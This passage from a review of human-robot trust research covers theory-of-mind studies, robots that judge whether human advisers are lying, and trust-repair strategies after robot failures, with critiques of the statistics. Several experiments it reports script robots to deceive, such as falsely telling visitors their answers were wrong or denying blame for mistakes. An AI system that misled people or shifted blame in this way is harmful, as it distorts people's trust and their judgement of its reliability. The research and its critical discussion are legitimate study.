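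Asking people to choose both before and after the advice is better than counting how often they comply, because it separates advice that changed someone's mind from advice they already agreed with. It also creates a new problem, since a participant who confuses Vector's left with their own may appear to reject advice they meant to follow. The Director Task could help by identifying the people most likely to make this mistake.

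Both papers describe the design of the physical maze experiment but report no results, so evidence on whether a robot's theory of mind improves trust calibration has to come from other experiments.

### Trusting a robot that gets it wrong

One of these, *Evaluating the Effect of Theory of Mind on People's Trust* (2022), appeared at the same Naples conference as the three-persona study. Rossi, Andriella and colleagues took a TIAGo robot to a fantasy festival in Barcelona, where 123 visitors played a guessing game about books. European, Italian, Spanish and Catalan grants paid for the work, with no Node funding.

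The robot first guessed a book's publication date from hints by the visitor and a second player, who was secretly an actor and always lied. In the theory-of-mind version, the robot announced that it had spotted the lie. In each version it then gave either the right date or a wrong one. After a short chat about books, the roles changed and the visitor had to choose between two dates. The robot told every visitor that their answer was wrong, even when it was right, and invited them to change it. A hidden operator controlled the robot throughout.

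Afterwards visitors rated how reliable the robot was, on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Robot's own guess | With theory of mind | Without theory of mind |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 4.88 | 4.50 |
| Wrong | 3.75 | 2.59 |

Theory of mind raised the ratings (p = 0.011), but errors lowered them by more. The robot that had theory of mind but made errors averaged 3.75, below the 4.50 for the flawless robot without it, yet Rossi and colleagues conclude that people considered the first robot more reliable. The two robots scored almost the same (3.89 and 3.88) on a second scale, which measured people's faith in how the robot would cope with untried situations.

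A wrong guess lowered the robot's score by 1.1 points with theory of mind and by 1.9 points without it. The difference between these falls was not significant (p = 0.19) and may be due to chance, so it does not establish that theory of mind reduces the effect of an error.

Visitors' behaviour didn't follow their ratings. About 76% changed their answer when the robot told them to, with no significant difference between the four versions, and 30% of participants gave up a correct answer. The pricing study, by contrast, had found a possible effect on behaviour and none on the trust questionnaire. Rossi and colleagues suspect that the visitors were enjoying the novelty and had nothing to lose, and they suggest repeating the game with money at stake.

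Whether the extra trust in the faulty robot was a success depends on what people trusted it to do. The robot that caught the actor lying had shown a skill the other robot hadn't, so visitors had some reason to think it a better judge of honesty. But it had done just as badly on publication dates, so a visitor who concluded that it was better with dates was overtrusting it. A general rating of reliability can't separate the two conclusions. Even the skill at catching lies belonged to the robot's hidden operator. If a company sold a robot that merely talked this way, higher ratings would be a sign of overtrust.

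### Corrections that people refused

In 2025 the problem was the opposite. Hellou and colleagues had 98 people in Manchester work with Pepper to find three coloured balls in the right order. Participants saw a ball go into each of three boxes, then left the room to fill in a questionnaire. While they were out, the experimenter swapped two of the balls. When they came back, Pepper either corrected their false belief about where a ball was or went along with it. Pepper used a computer model of what the participant believed, so the study tested a working system.

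The correction made no significant difference to performance trust (p = 0.44) or moral trust (p = 0.75) on the MDMT. With groups of 50 and 48, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.57 standard deviations, so this one could easily have missed a small benefit. The correction was right, but 42 of the 50 people who received it rejected it.

Judged by the outcome, this was severe undertrust. But it seems more reasonable given that the participants had watched the balls go into the boxes and didn't know that anyone had moved them. Some said they were "surprised and suspicious" when Pepper contradicted them, and some trusted the experimenter more than the robot. Prompted by a participant's comment, Hellou and colleagues suggest that Pepper could have explained that it saw the experimenter make the swap. This would probably have helped a lot, because although Pepper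 kept track of what participants believed, it gave them little reason to think it knew better.

The eight people who accepted the correction scored about 1.7 points higher on moral trust than those who refused it. Hellou and colleagues think successful corrections may build moral trust. It is at least as likely that people who already trusted Pepper were readier to accept its correction. Eight people are also too few to conclude much from. The paper credits the Node's grant for Cangelosi's part, alongside European and Italian funding.

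In *Enhancing Robot Assistive Behaviour with Reinforcement Learning and Theory of Mind* (Andriella, Falcone and Rossi, 2024), 56 visitors to a national fair played a card-matching game with help from Furhat, a robot with an animated face. One version of the robot used theory of mind to work out from earlier moves which card the player was probably looking for. It could then tell the player that they had seen the shark several times and where the matching card was. Players took its hints more often than those of a version without theory of mind, and they also played better. This is the most encouraging result of the group because people relied more on useful help. However, the same part of the software tailored the hints and explained them, so the explanations may account for much of the improvement.

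The benefit also depends on the robot's model being accurate. An experiment in *Proceedings of 1st Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2025) gave robots false assumptions about their partner's attitude to risk, such as that a cautious person liked to gamble. Teams earned less and completed fewer tasks than when the assumption was right, both in simulations and with real people. The researchers inferred that trust would fall too.

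### When the robot decides whom to trust

A robot that takes advice from people has the five-year-old's problem of telling helpers from tricksters. Vinanzi and colleagues rebuilt the sticker experiment with Pepper in the child's place. The work came out before the Node began, with US Air Force funding, and Cangelosi was a co-author. Their model works as follows:

1. A person puts a sticker on one of two spots and tells the robot where it is. The robot follows the advice, looks for the sticker and records what happened. It does this six times with each person.
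2. If the advice was wrong, a robot with "mature" theory of mind records that the person believed the opposite of what they said. An "immature" one records that they believed it.
3. From these records the robot estimates the probabilities in a Bayesian network, a set of variables linked by how likely each is given the others. The four variables are what the person believes, where they point, what the robot believes and where it searches.
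4. When the person next gives advice, the robot calculates which spot is more likely to be right and searches there.
5. In a separate test the robot sees where the sticker is and predicts where this person would point.

With a helper, both versions assigned a 65% probability to the spot the person indicated. With a trickster, the mature version assigned 65% to the other spot and found the sticker, while the immature version was misled. These results match those of the older and younger children, respectively. However, the programmers set the level of maturity, so the model shows how such an ability could work but does not show a robot developing it.

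The second step has a weakness. The mature robot treats all wrong advice as deception, so it would apparently record an honest mistake as a lie. The experiment couldn't reveal this because the advisers had placed the sticker themselves and always knew where it was.

For someone it has never met, the robot uses its memories of other people. It gives each remembered episode an importance value:

importance = |*I* − *H*| / (Δ*t* + 1)

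*I* is the information in the episode, *H* is the average information across all episodes with that person, and Δ*t* is the time since the episode happened. Rarer events carry more information, so a betrayal by a reliable helper counts for more than another piece of good advice. Older episodes count for less. The robot discards the least important episodes and makes extra copies of the most important. It then samples five and adds a mirror image of each, so that it doesn't favour one side of the table. These ten episodes determine its first impression of the stranger.

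Vinanzi and colleagues simulated robots with different histories and scored their trust in a newcomer from −1 (certain the newcomer is a trickster) to +1 (certain the newcomer is a helper).

| People the robot had met | Average trust in a stranger |
|---|---|
| 8 helpers | 0.53 |
| 6 helpers, 2 tricksters | 0.19 |
| 4 of each | −0.01 |
| 2 helpers, 6 tricksters | −0.24 |
| 8 tricksters | −0.53 |

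They wanted the robot to have a "firm but changeable prejudice" about new people, much as infants learn from their carers whether the world is safe. But a hospital robot that several confused patients had misdirected would then start out distrusting the next patient, who had done nothing wrong.

This has since become a small field. Vinanzi, Romeo and colleagues (2026), in *Computational models of artificial and natural trust in robotics*, found 101 papers from 2013 to 2023 that built and tested such a model. They call a robot's assessment of others "artificial trust", and its estimate of how far others trust it "natural trust". In the review's example of artificial trust, a robot helps someone set the table. If the person keeps dropping plates, the robot offers to carry them and suggests that the person bring the cutlery. *ToP-ToM* (2023), a model of natural trust, treats natural trust as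 second-order theory of mind, because the robot has to represent what a person thinks of the robot.

"Trust" may be the wrong word for a robot's forecast of how well a person will do. As defined for people, trust requires having something to lose, and a robot loses nothing when a plate breaks. The person may still take the forecast personally, so people's reactions are worth studying in their own right.

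The last two studies in Nesset's thesis examined people's attitudes to artificial "trust" (her quotation marks) and whether trust between people and robots can be transactional. Transactional trust presumably means trust that each side gives in return for the other's. If people do respond that way, a robot could gain their trust by appearing to trust them first, without getting any better at its job. The thesis also recommends ways to build artificial trust into robots.

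## 2023–2026: what a robot can say after it fails

Several of the Node's later publications are about robots that have already failed someone. Researchers call a failure that lowers trust a trust violation, and most divide violations into two kinds. In a competence violation, the robot can't do the job, for example because it misreads a sensor and picks a blocked path. This mainly threatens performance trust. In an integrity violation, the robot goes against its partner's principles, for example by lying, which mainly threatens moral trust.

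The same failure can look like either kind. A delivery robot may arrive late because it got lost, or because its operator served a better-paying customer first, and the person waiting can often learn the reason only from the robot. The robot's manner may also matter, since researchers writing for Robohub report that people treat a motionless robot's mistake as a malfunction but judge the same mistake from an expressive robot more as they would a person's.

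A repair strategy is whatever a robot says or does after a failure to regain trust. Esterwood and Robert's *Having the Right Attitude* (2022) reviewed earlier experiments on four common strategies and found little agreement among their results.

| Strategy | What the robot does | Results of earlier robot experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Apology | Expresses regret | Three found that it repaired trust, three found no effect, one found harm |
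| Denial | Rejects blame, often shifting it elsewhere | One found that it worked, one found no effect, one found no benefit for competence and harm for integrity |
| Explanation or justification | Gives a reason for the failure | One found that it worked, three found no effect, one found only that the robot seemed less deceitful |
| Promise | Says it will do better | One found that it worked only with an explanation, one that it improved only perceived benevolence |

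Researchers disagree about whether a robot should blame itself or outside causes. According to *WSM-Aware HRI* (2026), apologies in which a robot accepts responsibility tend to work better than denials. *When Robots Say No* (2025) describes a navigation experiment in which blaming outside causes repaired trust best. How much people should trust the robot afterwards depends on which account is true, because a faulty sensor makes it a worse navigator and a delay caused by a fallen shelf does not.

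### Promises and repeated failures

Incongruence is a mismatch between what a robot says and what its gestures or movements show, such as saying "left" while pointing right. *Robot Broken Promise?* (2023), by Nesset, Romeo and colleagues including Hastie and Rajendran, reports an online study in which a robot repeatedly failed in this way. Each of the robot's attempts to repair trust was an apology, sometimes with a warning or a promise added.

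Incongruence significantly lowered trust. When the robot promised to do better and then failed again, trust fell significantly more than when it had given a general apology. This makes sense because the second failure also broke a promise, so a person who had blamed the first on poor skill now had a reason to doubt the robot's word as well.

An unreliable robot that promises not to fail again will often break that promise. If it fails on 5% of its tasks, it has only a 36% chance of completing the next 20 without a failure (0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.36). A warning from that robot is more honest than a promise, and more useful because it tells people to keep checking.

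Nesset and colleagues compared a promise with an apology, so their result doesn't show that a broken promise is worse than silence. Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, describe it as a comparison with a robot that made no response, which would be a stronger result than the one reported.

A follow-up, *Broken Trust* (2024), replaced the robot with a human actor who failed in the same kind of way. Trust in the actor fell after the first failure but not significantly after the second, whichever repair the actor used. The choice of repair had a significant effect when the robot repeated its failure, but not when the actor did. Nesset's thesis includes studies of both the robot and the actor.

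These results don't establish that people hold robots to their promises more strictly than they hold other people. As with the earlier video studies of voice, finding an effect in only one group doesn't show that the groups differ. The robot results also came from the earlier study, so the researchers had not assigned participants at random to a robot or a person. Any difference between the two sets of participants could have contributed to the different results.

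### Pepper in a fabric maze

Romeo, Torre and colleagues, including Cangelosi, tested trust repair with a physical robot in *The Effect of Voice and Repair Strategy on Trust Formation and Repair* (2025). Grants from Manchester and two Stockholm universities paid for the study, and the paper credits the Node with part of the funding.

A pilot study helped the team choose which trust repair strategies to test. Fifty people watched videos of Pepper giving directions in a maze. After each video, the researchers told them the robot had made a mistake and asked how it could regain their trust. Of six options, the three most popular were justifying the mistake, promising to do better and denying fault. Apology, one of the most studied strategies, was not among them, so the team left it out of the main experiment. The pilot measured which strategies people expected to work, and those expectations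 may have been wrong.

For the main experiment, the researchers hung sheets of blue fabric in a four-by-five-metre room. Sixty people took part, one at a time, from a room next door, where they saw only the view from the front of the robot, Pepper. They had to find a treasure and get Pepper back to the entrance before its battery ran out. Those who succeeded received a second supermarket voucher, worth 50 Swedish crowns.

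At each junction Pepper listed the available directions and recommended one, and the participant chose. A hidden operator drove the robot. Some recommendations, including the very first, led to a dead end, where Pepper admitted that the road was closed or that they had gone the wrong way. It then gave one of three responses:

- **Justification:** its sensors must have been wrong, perhaps because the maze had so many walls.
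- **Promise:** it would not happen again, and Pepper would navigate better next time.
- **Denial:** its sensor readings had been correct, it was not to blame, and it did not know what had happened.

Half the participants heard Pepper's default voice, which is high and childlike. The others heard a custom synthetic voice that sounded like an adult woman. The two voices and three repairs made six groups of ten people.

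The researchers recorded how quickly participants decided and how often they followed the advice. Afterwards, participants filled in the MDMT questionnaire. They decided about a quarter of a second faster with the justifying robot than with the denying one, but the type of repair had no overall effect on whether they followed the robot's advice.

### What the maze counts show

According to the abstract, people trusted the robot with the custom voice more in the game but indicated the opposite in the questionnaires. The paper's counts don't support the claim about behaviour. The percentages below are new calculations from those counts, and Romeo and colleagues didn't report them.

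| Repair | Default voice: advice followed | Custom voice: advice followed |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | 145 of 180 (80.6%) | 141 of 157 (89.8%) |
| Justification | 147 of 167 (88.0%) | 161 of 185 (87.0%) |
| Promise | 158 of 181 (87.3%) | 146 of 184 (79.3%) |
| All | 450 of 528 (85.2%) | 448 of 526 (85.2%) |

People followed the custom voice more often than the other voice when the robot denied its mistake and less often when it made a promise, so overall they followed both equally often.

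The claim in the abstract probably comes from misreading a regression coefficient. The paper reports a voice effect of 0.76 in log-odds (p = 0.031). Under denial, people accepted the default voice's advice 145 times and refused it 35 times, which gives odds of 4.14 to 1. They accepted the custom voice's advice 141 times and refused it 16 times, which gives odds of 8.81 to 1. The ratio of these odds is 2.13, and its natural logarithm is about 0.76.

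The denial groups alone therefore reproduce the reported coefficient. When a model includes an interaction between voice and repair, the coefficient for voice usually describes its effect in one reference group. The researchers used the statistical software R, which by default takes the alphabetically first category as the reference, and "denial" comes before "justify" and "promising". The reported interaction of −1.37 also fits this reading, because it is close to the change in the voice effect between denial and promise calculated from the raw counts, −1.34.

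The questionnaire evidence is also weaker than the abstract suggests. Voice had no significant overall effect on either MDMT score, though its effect depended on the type of repair (p = 0.004 for performance trust and p = 0.044 for moral trust). Ratings were highest when the robot used the default voice and justified its mistakes. So the study doesn't show that people said they preferred one voice while their behaviour favoured the other.

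The remaining result is the interaction between voice and repair, where a voice that helped with one repair seemed to hurt with another. This could be real, but each group had only ten people, who made about 18 decisions each. One stubborn participant could account for most of the gap between the voices when the robot made a promise, and three people attributed their choices to their own attitudes, such as stubbornness. The statistical model allows for individual differences, but ten people are too few to estimate them well.

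### Whether the repairs worked

Romeo and colleagues concluded that all three repairs worked. Of the 60 participants, 53 said Pepper had regained their trust after its mistake. Among the 44 who encountered at least two errors, the rate of following advice did not change significantly after the second error (p = 0.472).

Neither result shows that the repairs had any effect, because the study had no group in which Pepper made a mistake and then said nothing about it. Trust might have recovered anyway, or might never have fallen far. The first error came at the first junction, so there was no earlier behaviour to compare with. The yes-or-no question was also worded as if people had lost trust, although one of the 60 had encountered no errors.

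The comparison of rates before and after the second error is also imprecise, with a confidence interval that allows a difference of about nine percentage points. Even a perfectly stable rate would be weak evidence about trust, because people with few other clues do best to keep following advice that is better than a guess, even after losing some faith in it, as in the earlier maze example.

The researchers acknowledged several of these limits. They said that the stakes were low, so the mistakes may not have seriously damaged trust, and that this might also explain why denial did no harm. They also noted that the groups were small and that people's routes exposed them to different numbers of errors. They tested only competence violations, and each repair came straight after the violation. Four participants said that Pepper should have taken responsibility and apologised, the option the pilot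 had ruled out.

### A silent robot for comparison

Esterwood and Robert's own experiment included the missing group, in which the robot stayed silent after an error. They recruited 100 people online to work in a virtual warehouse, where a robot fetched ten boxes and the participant checked the serial numbers. The robot brought the wrong box on the third, sixth and ninth turns. A fifth of the participants were in the silent group. For the others, the robot apologised, denied the mistake, explained it or promised to do better after each error. Participants answered three questions about trust before and after every error.

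After each error, trust in the silent robot fell by about a point more than trust in a robot that made no errors. But whether the robot stayed silent or used one of the four repairs made no significant difference to trust after the first error (p = 0.063), the second (p = 0.30) or the third (p = 0.766). With 20 people per group, the study could have missed a modest benefit from the repairs, especially after the first error, where the p-value was close to the usual threshold.

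After the second error, promises worked better for people who already liked the idea of working with robots. The robot had broken its first promise by then, so enthusiasts may be more forgiving of a broken promise than sceptics are. But the pattern appeared after only one of the three errors, and it needs to be replicated before anyone designs a robot around it.

In a larger study by the same researchers, with 240 people, no strategy fully repaired the robot's perceived trustworthiness after three mistakes, according to the University of Michigan School of Information's *Robot* (2023). Full repair is a questionable target because three mistakes are evidence about a robot. Someone who trusts it exactly as much afterwards has either ignored them or trusted it too little to begin with. Esterwood sensibly recommended that robots master a new task before they try to win back trust.

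Partial recovery is easier to find. In *Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (2025), average trust in a robot delivering materials rose from 65.3 to 76.5 after a success and fell to 57.0 after a failure. After the robot apologised with a sad face, trust rose to 65.6, recovering 44% of the loss. For a robot gathering information, the figure was 38%. Unlike the maze study, this one measured a baseline, but all participants went through the same sequence, so some of the recovery may be due to time passing.

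### Errors and choices

A robot can also cause harm through a choice rather than an error. *Trust Violations due to Error or Choice* (Kox, Hennekens and colleagues, 2025) reports a study, funded by the Dutch Ministry of Defence, in which 44 students each went on two simulated military missions. A virtual partner, either a soldier or a four-legged robot, led the way and was supposed to detect explosives. On each mission, an explosive went off just ahead of the participant.

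On one mission, the partner then said that it had failed and that its sensor was too weak. On the other, it said that it had chosen the quickest route because they were losing time. Participants rated the partner from 1 to 5 at three points.

| Partner's explanation | Quality rated | Before the explosion | After the explosion | After the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error | Ability | 4.0 | 2.4 | 3.0 |
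| Error | Benevolence | 3.8 | 3.1 | 3.8 |
| Error | Integrity | 3.9 | 3.0 | 3.8 |
| Choice | Ability | 4.2 | 2.4 | 2.8 |
| Choice | Benevolence | 4.0 | 3.2 | 2.7 |
| Choice | Integrity | 4.1 | 3.1 | 3.2 |

This experiment also had no condition in which the partner stayed silent, so some of the recovery may be people getting over the shock. But what the partner said evidently mattered, because benevolence rose after one explanation and fell after the other, and getting over the shock can't easily explain that difference.

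The drop in perceived benevolence looks like good calibration. People learned from an honest explanation that their partner would risk their safety to save time, and they were right to trust it less.

The rise in perceived ability after the error explanation is harder to justify, because the partner had just admitted that its sensor couldn't detect the explosive, and detecting explosives was its job. Some participants seem to have blamed the sensor rather than the partner, even when the partner was a robot and the sensor was part of it. Kox and colleagues also suggest that admitting fault made the explanation work like an apology. If so, a machine can make people more confident in it by admitting that it is unreliable.

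The study found no difference between the human and the robot, whereas *Broken Trust* did find one. Both partners were characters on a screen with few ways to interact, so the contrast between them may have been too slight to affect the result. The two studies also used different failures, and neither settles whether people forgive humans more easily.

### Repairs that change the outcome

In an online experiment, *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes* (2025), Nagy, Khavas and colleagues compared an apology, a denial, an explanation, compensation and silence after a robot repeatedly committed either moral or performance violations during a shared task. Moral violations did more harm than performance violations to moral trust and to people's willingness to work with the robot again. Apologies, denials and explanations did not repair the damage. Compensation was the most effective response,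 raising trust and willingness to collaborate and reducing discomfort.

Compensation can make it more sensible to rely on a robot, even though it doesn't make the robot more accurate. In the earlier example of a robot that is right 80% of the time, good advice saved a minute and bad advice wasted ten, so following it lost 1.2 minutes on average. If the robot could make up eight of those ten minutes, following it would gain 0.4 minutes on average (0.8 × 1 − 0.2 × 2). People would then be right to trust it more, provided that the compensation was dependable.

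Fixing the mistake is the most direct form of repair. Tabatabaei and colleagues had 54 people solve tangram puzzles (pictures made from geometric pieces) with a robot arm that failed during three of the six puzzles. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place or failed to grip one. Afterwards it did one of three things:

- It carried on as if nothing had happened.
- It said that something might have gone wrong, apologised and asked the person to fix anything that needed fixing.
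- It named the fault and apologised, and it also corrected a misplaced or dropped piece.

People rated the robot higher when it showed some awareness of its failure, particularly after the gripping and placing errors. It's unclear how much of the increase was due to awareness, since an aware robot always apologised and the most aware one also repaired the damage. For a designer, it may be enough to know that the combination raised ratings. A robot has to detect a failure before it can apologise for it or put it right, and in the maze study a hidden operator detected the failures for it.

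Repeating the same failure harmed trust in the robot and its perceived intelligence less than three different failures did. This fits with calibration, because people can plan around an arm that always fumbles its grip but don't know what to check when it fails in a new way each time.

### Enough trust for the job

In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) treat repair as one part of a larger problem. They work at the University of Bristol under a separate research council grant, and published parts of their argument at the TAS programme's second symposium in 2024. They focus on teams in dangerous places, such as firefighters searching a building with several robots. Trust in these teams can become inadequate even when nothing has failed, because the situation has changed and the next task requires more trust.

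They propose "trust satisficing", which means keeping trust good enough for the task at hand. A team can do this by building or repairing trust, or by reducing it when a robot is becoming a poor match for the work. The team can also lower the trust it needs by giving a person more control. For example, a search robot that has to choose between watching a building and helping a civilian leave should pass the decision to a human teammate.

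This doesn't assume that lost trust is always worth recovering. If a robot's camera is full of smoke, an apology won't help it see, but an operator can take over the steering. The word "enough" is the weak point, because a team might trust a robot enough to carry on with a mission and still trust it more than they should. Somebody therefore has to base the threshold on what the robot can do.

The proposal is a framework, and no experiment has yet shown that managing trust this way improves a mission. It also depends on measuring trust while people work, when they have no time for questionnaires. Webb and Hunt have examined one possible measure, how closely a person's movements synchronise with the robot's. Like other behavioural measures, it is hard to interpret, since someone may match a robot's pace because they trust it or because they are afraid to let it out of their sight.
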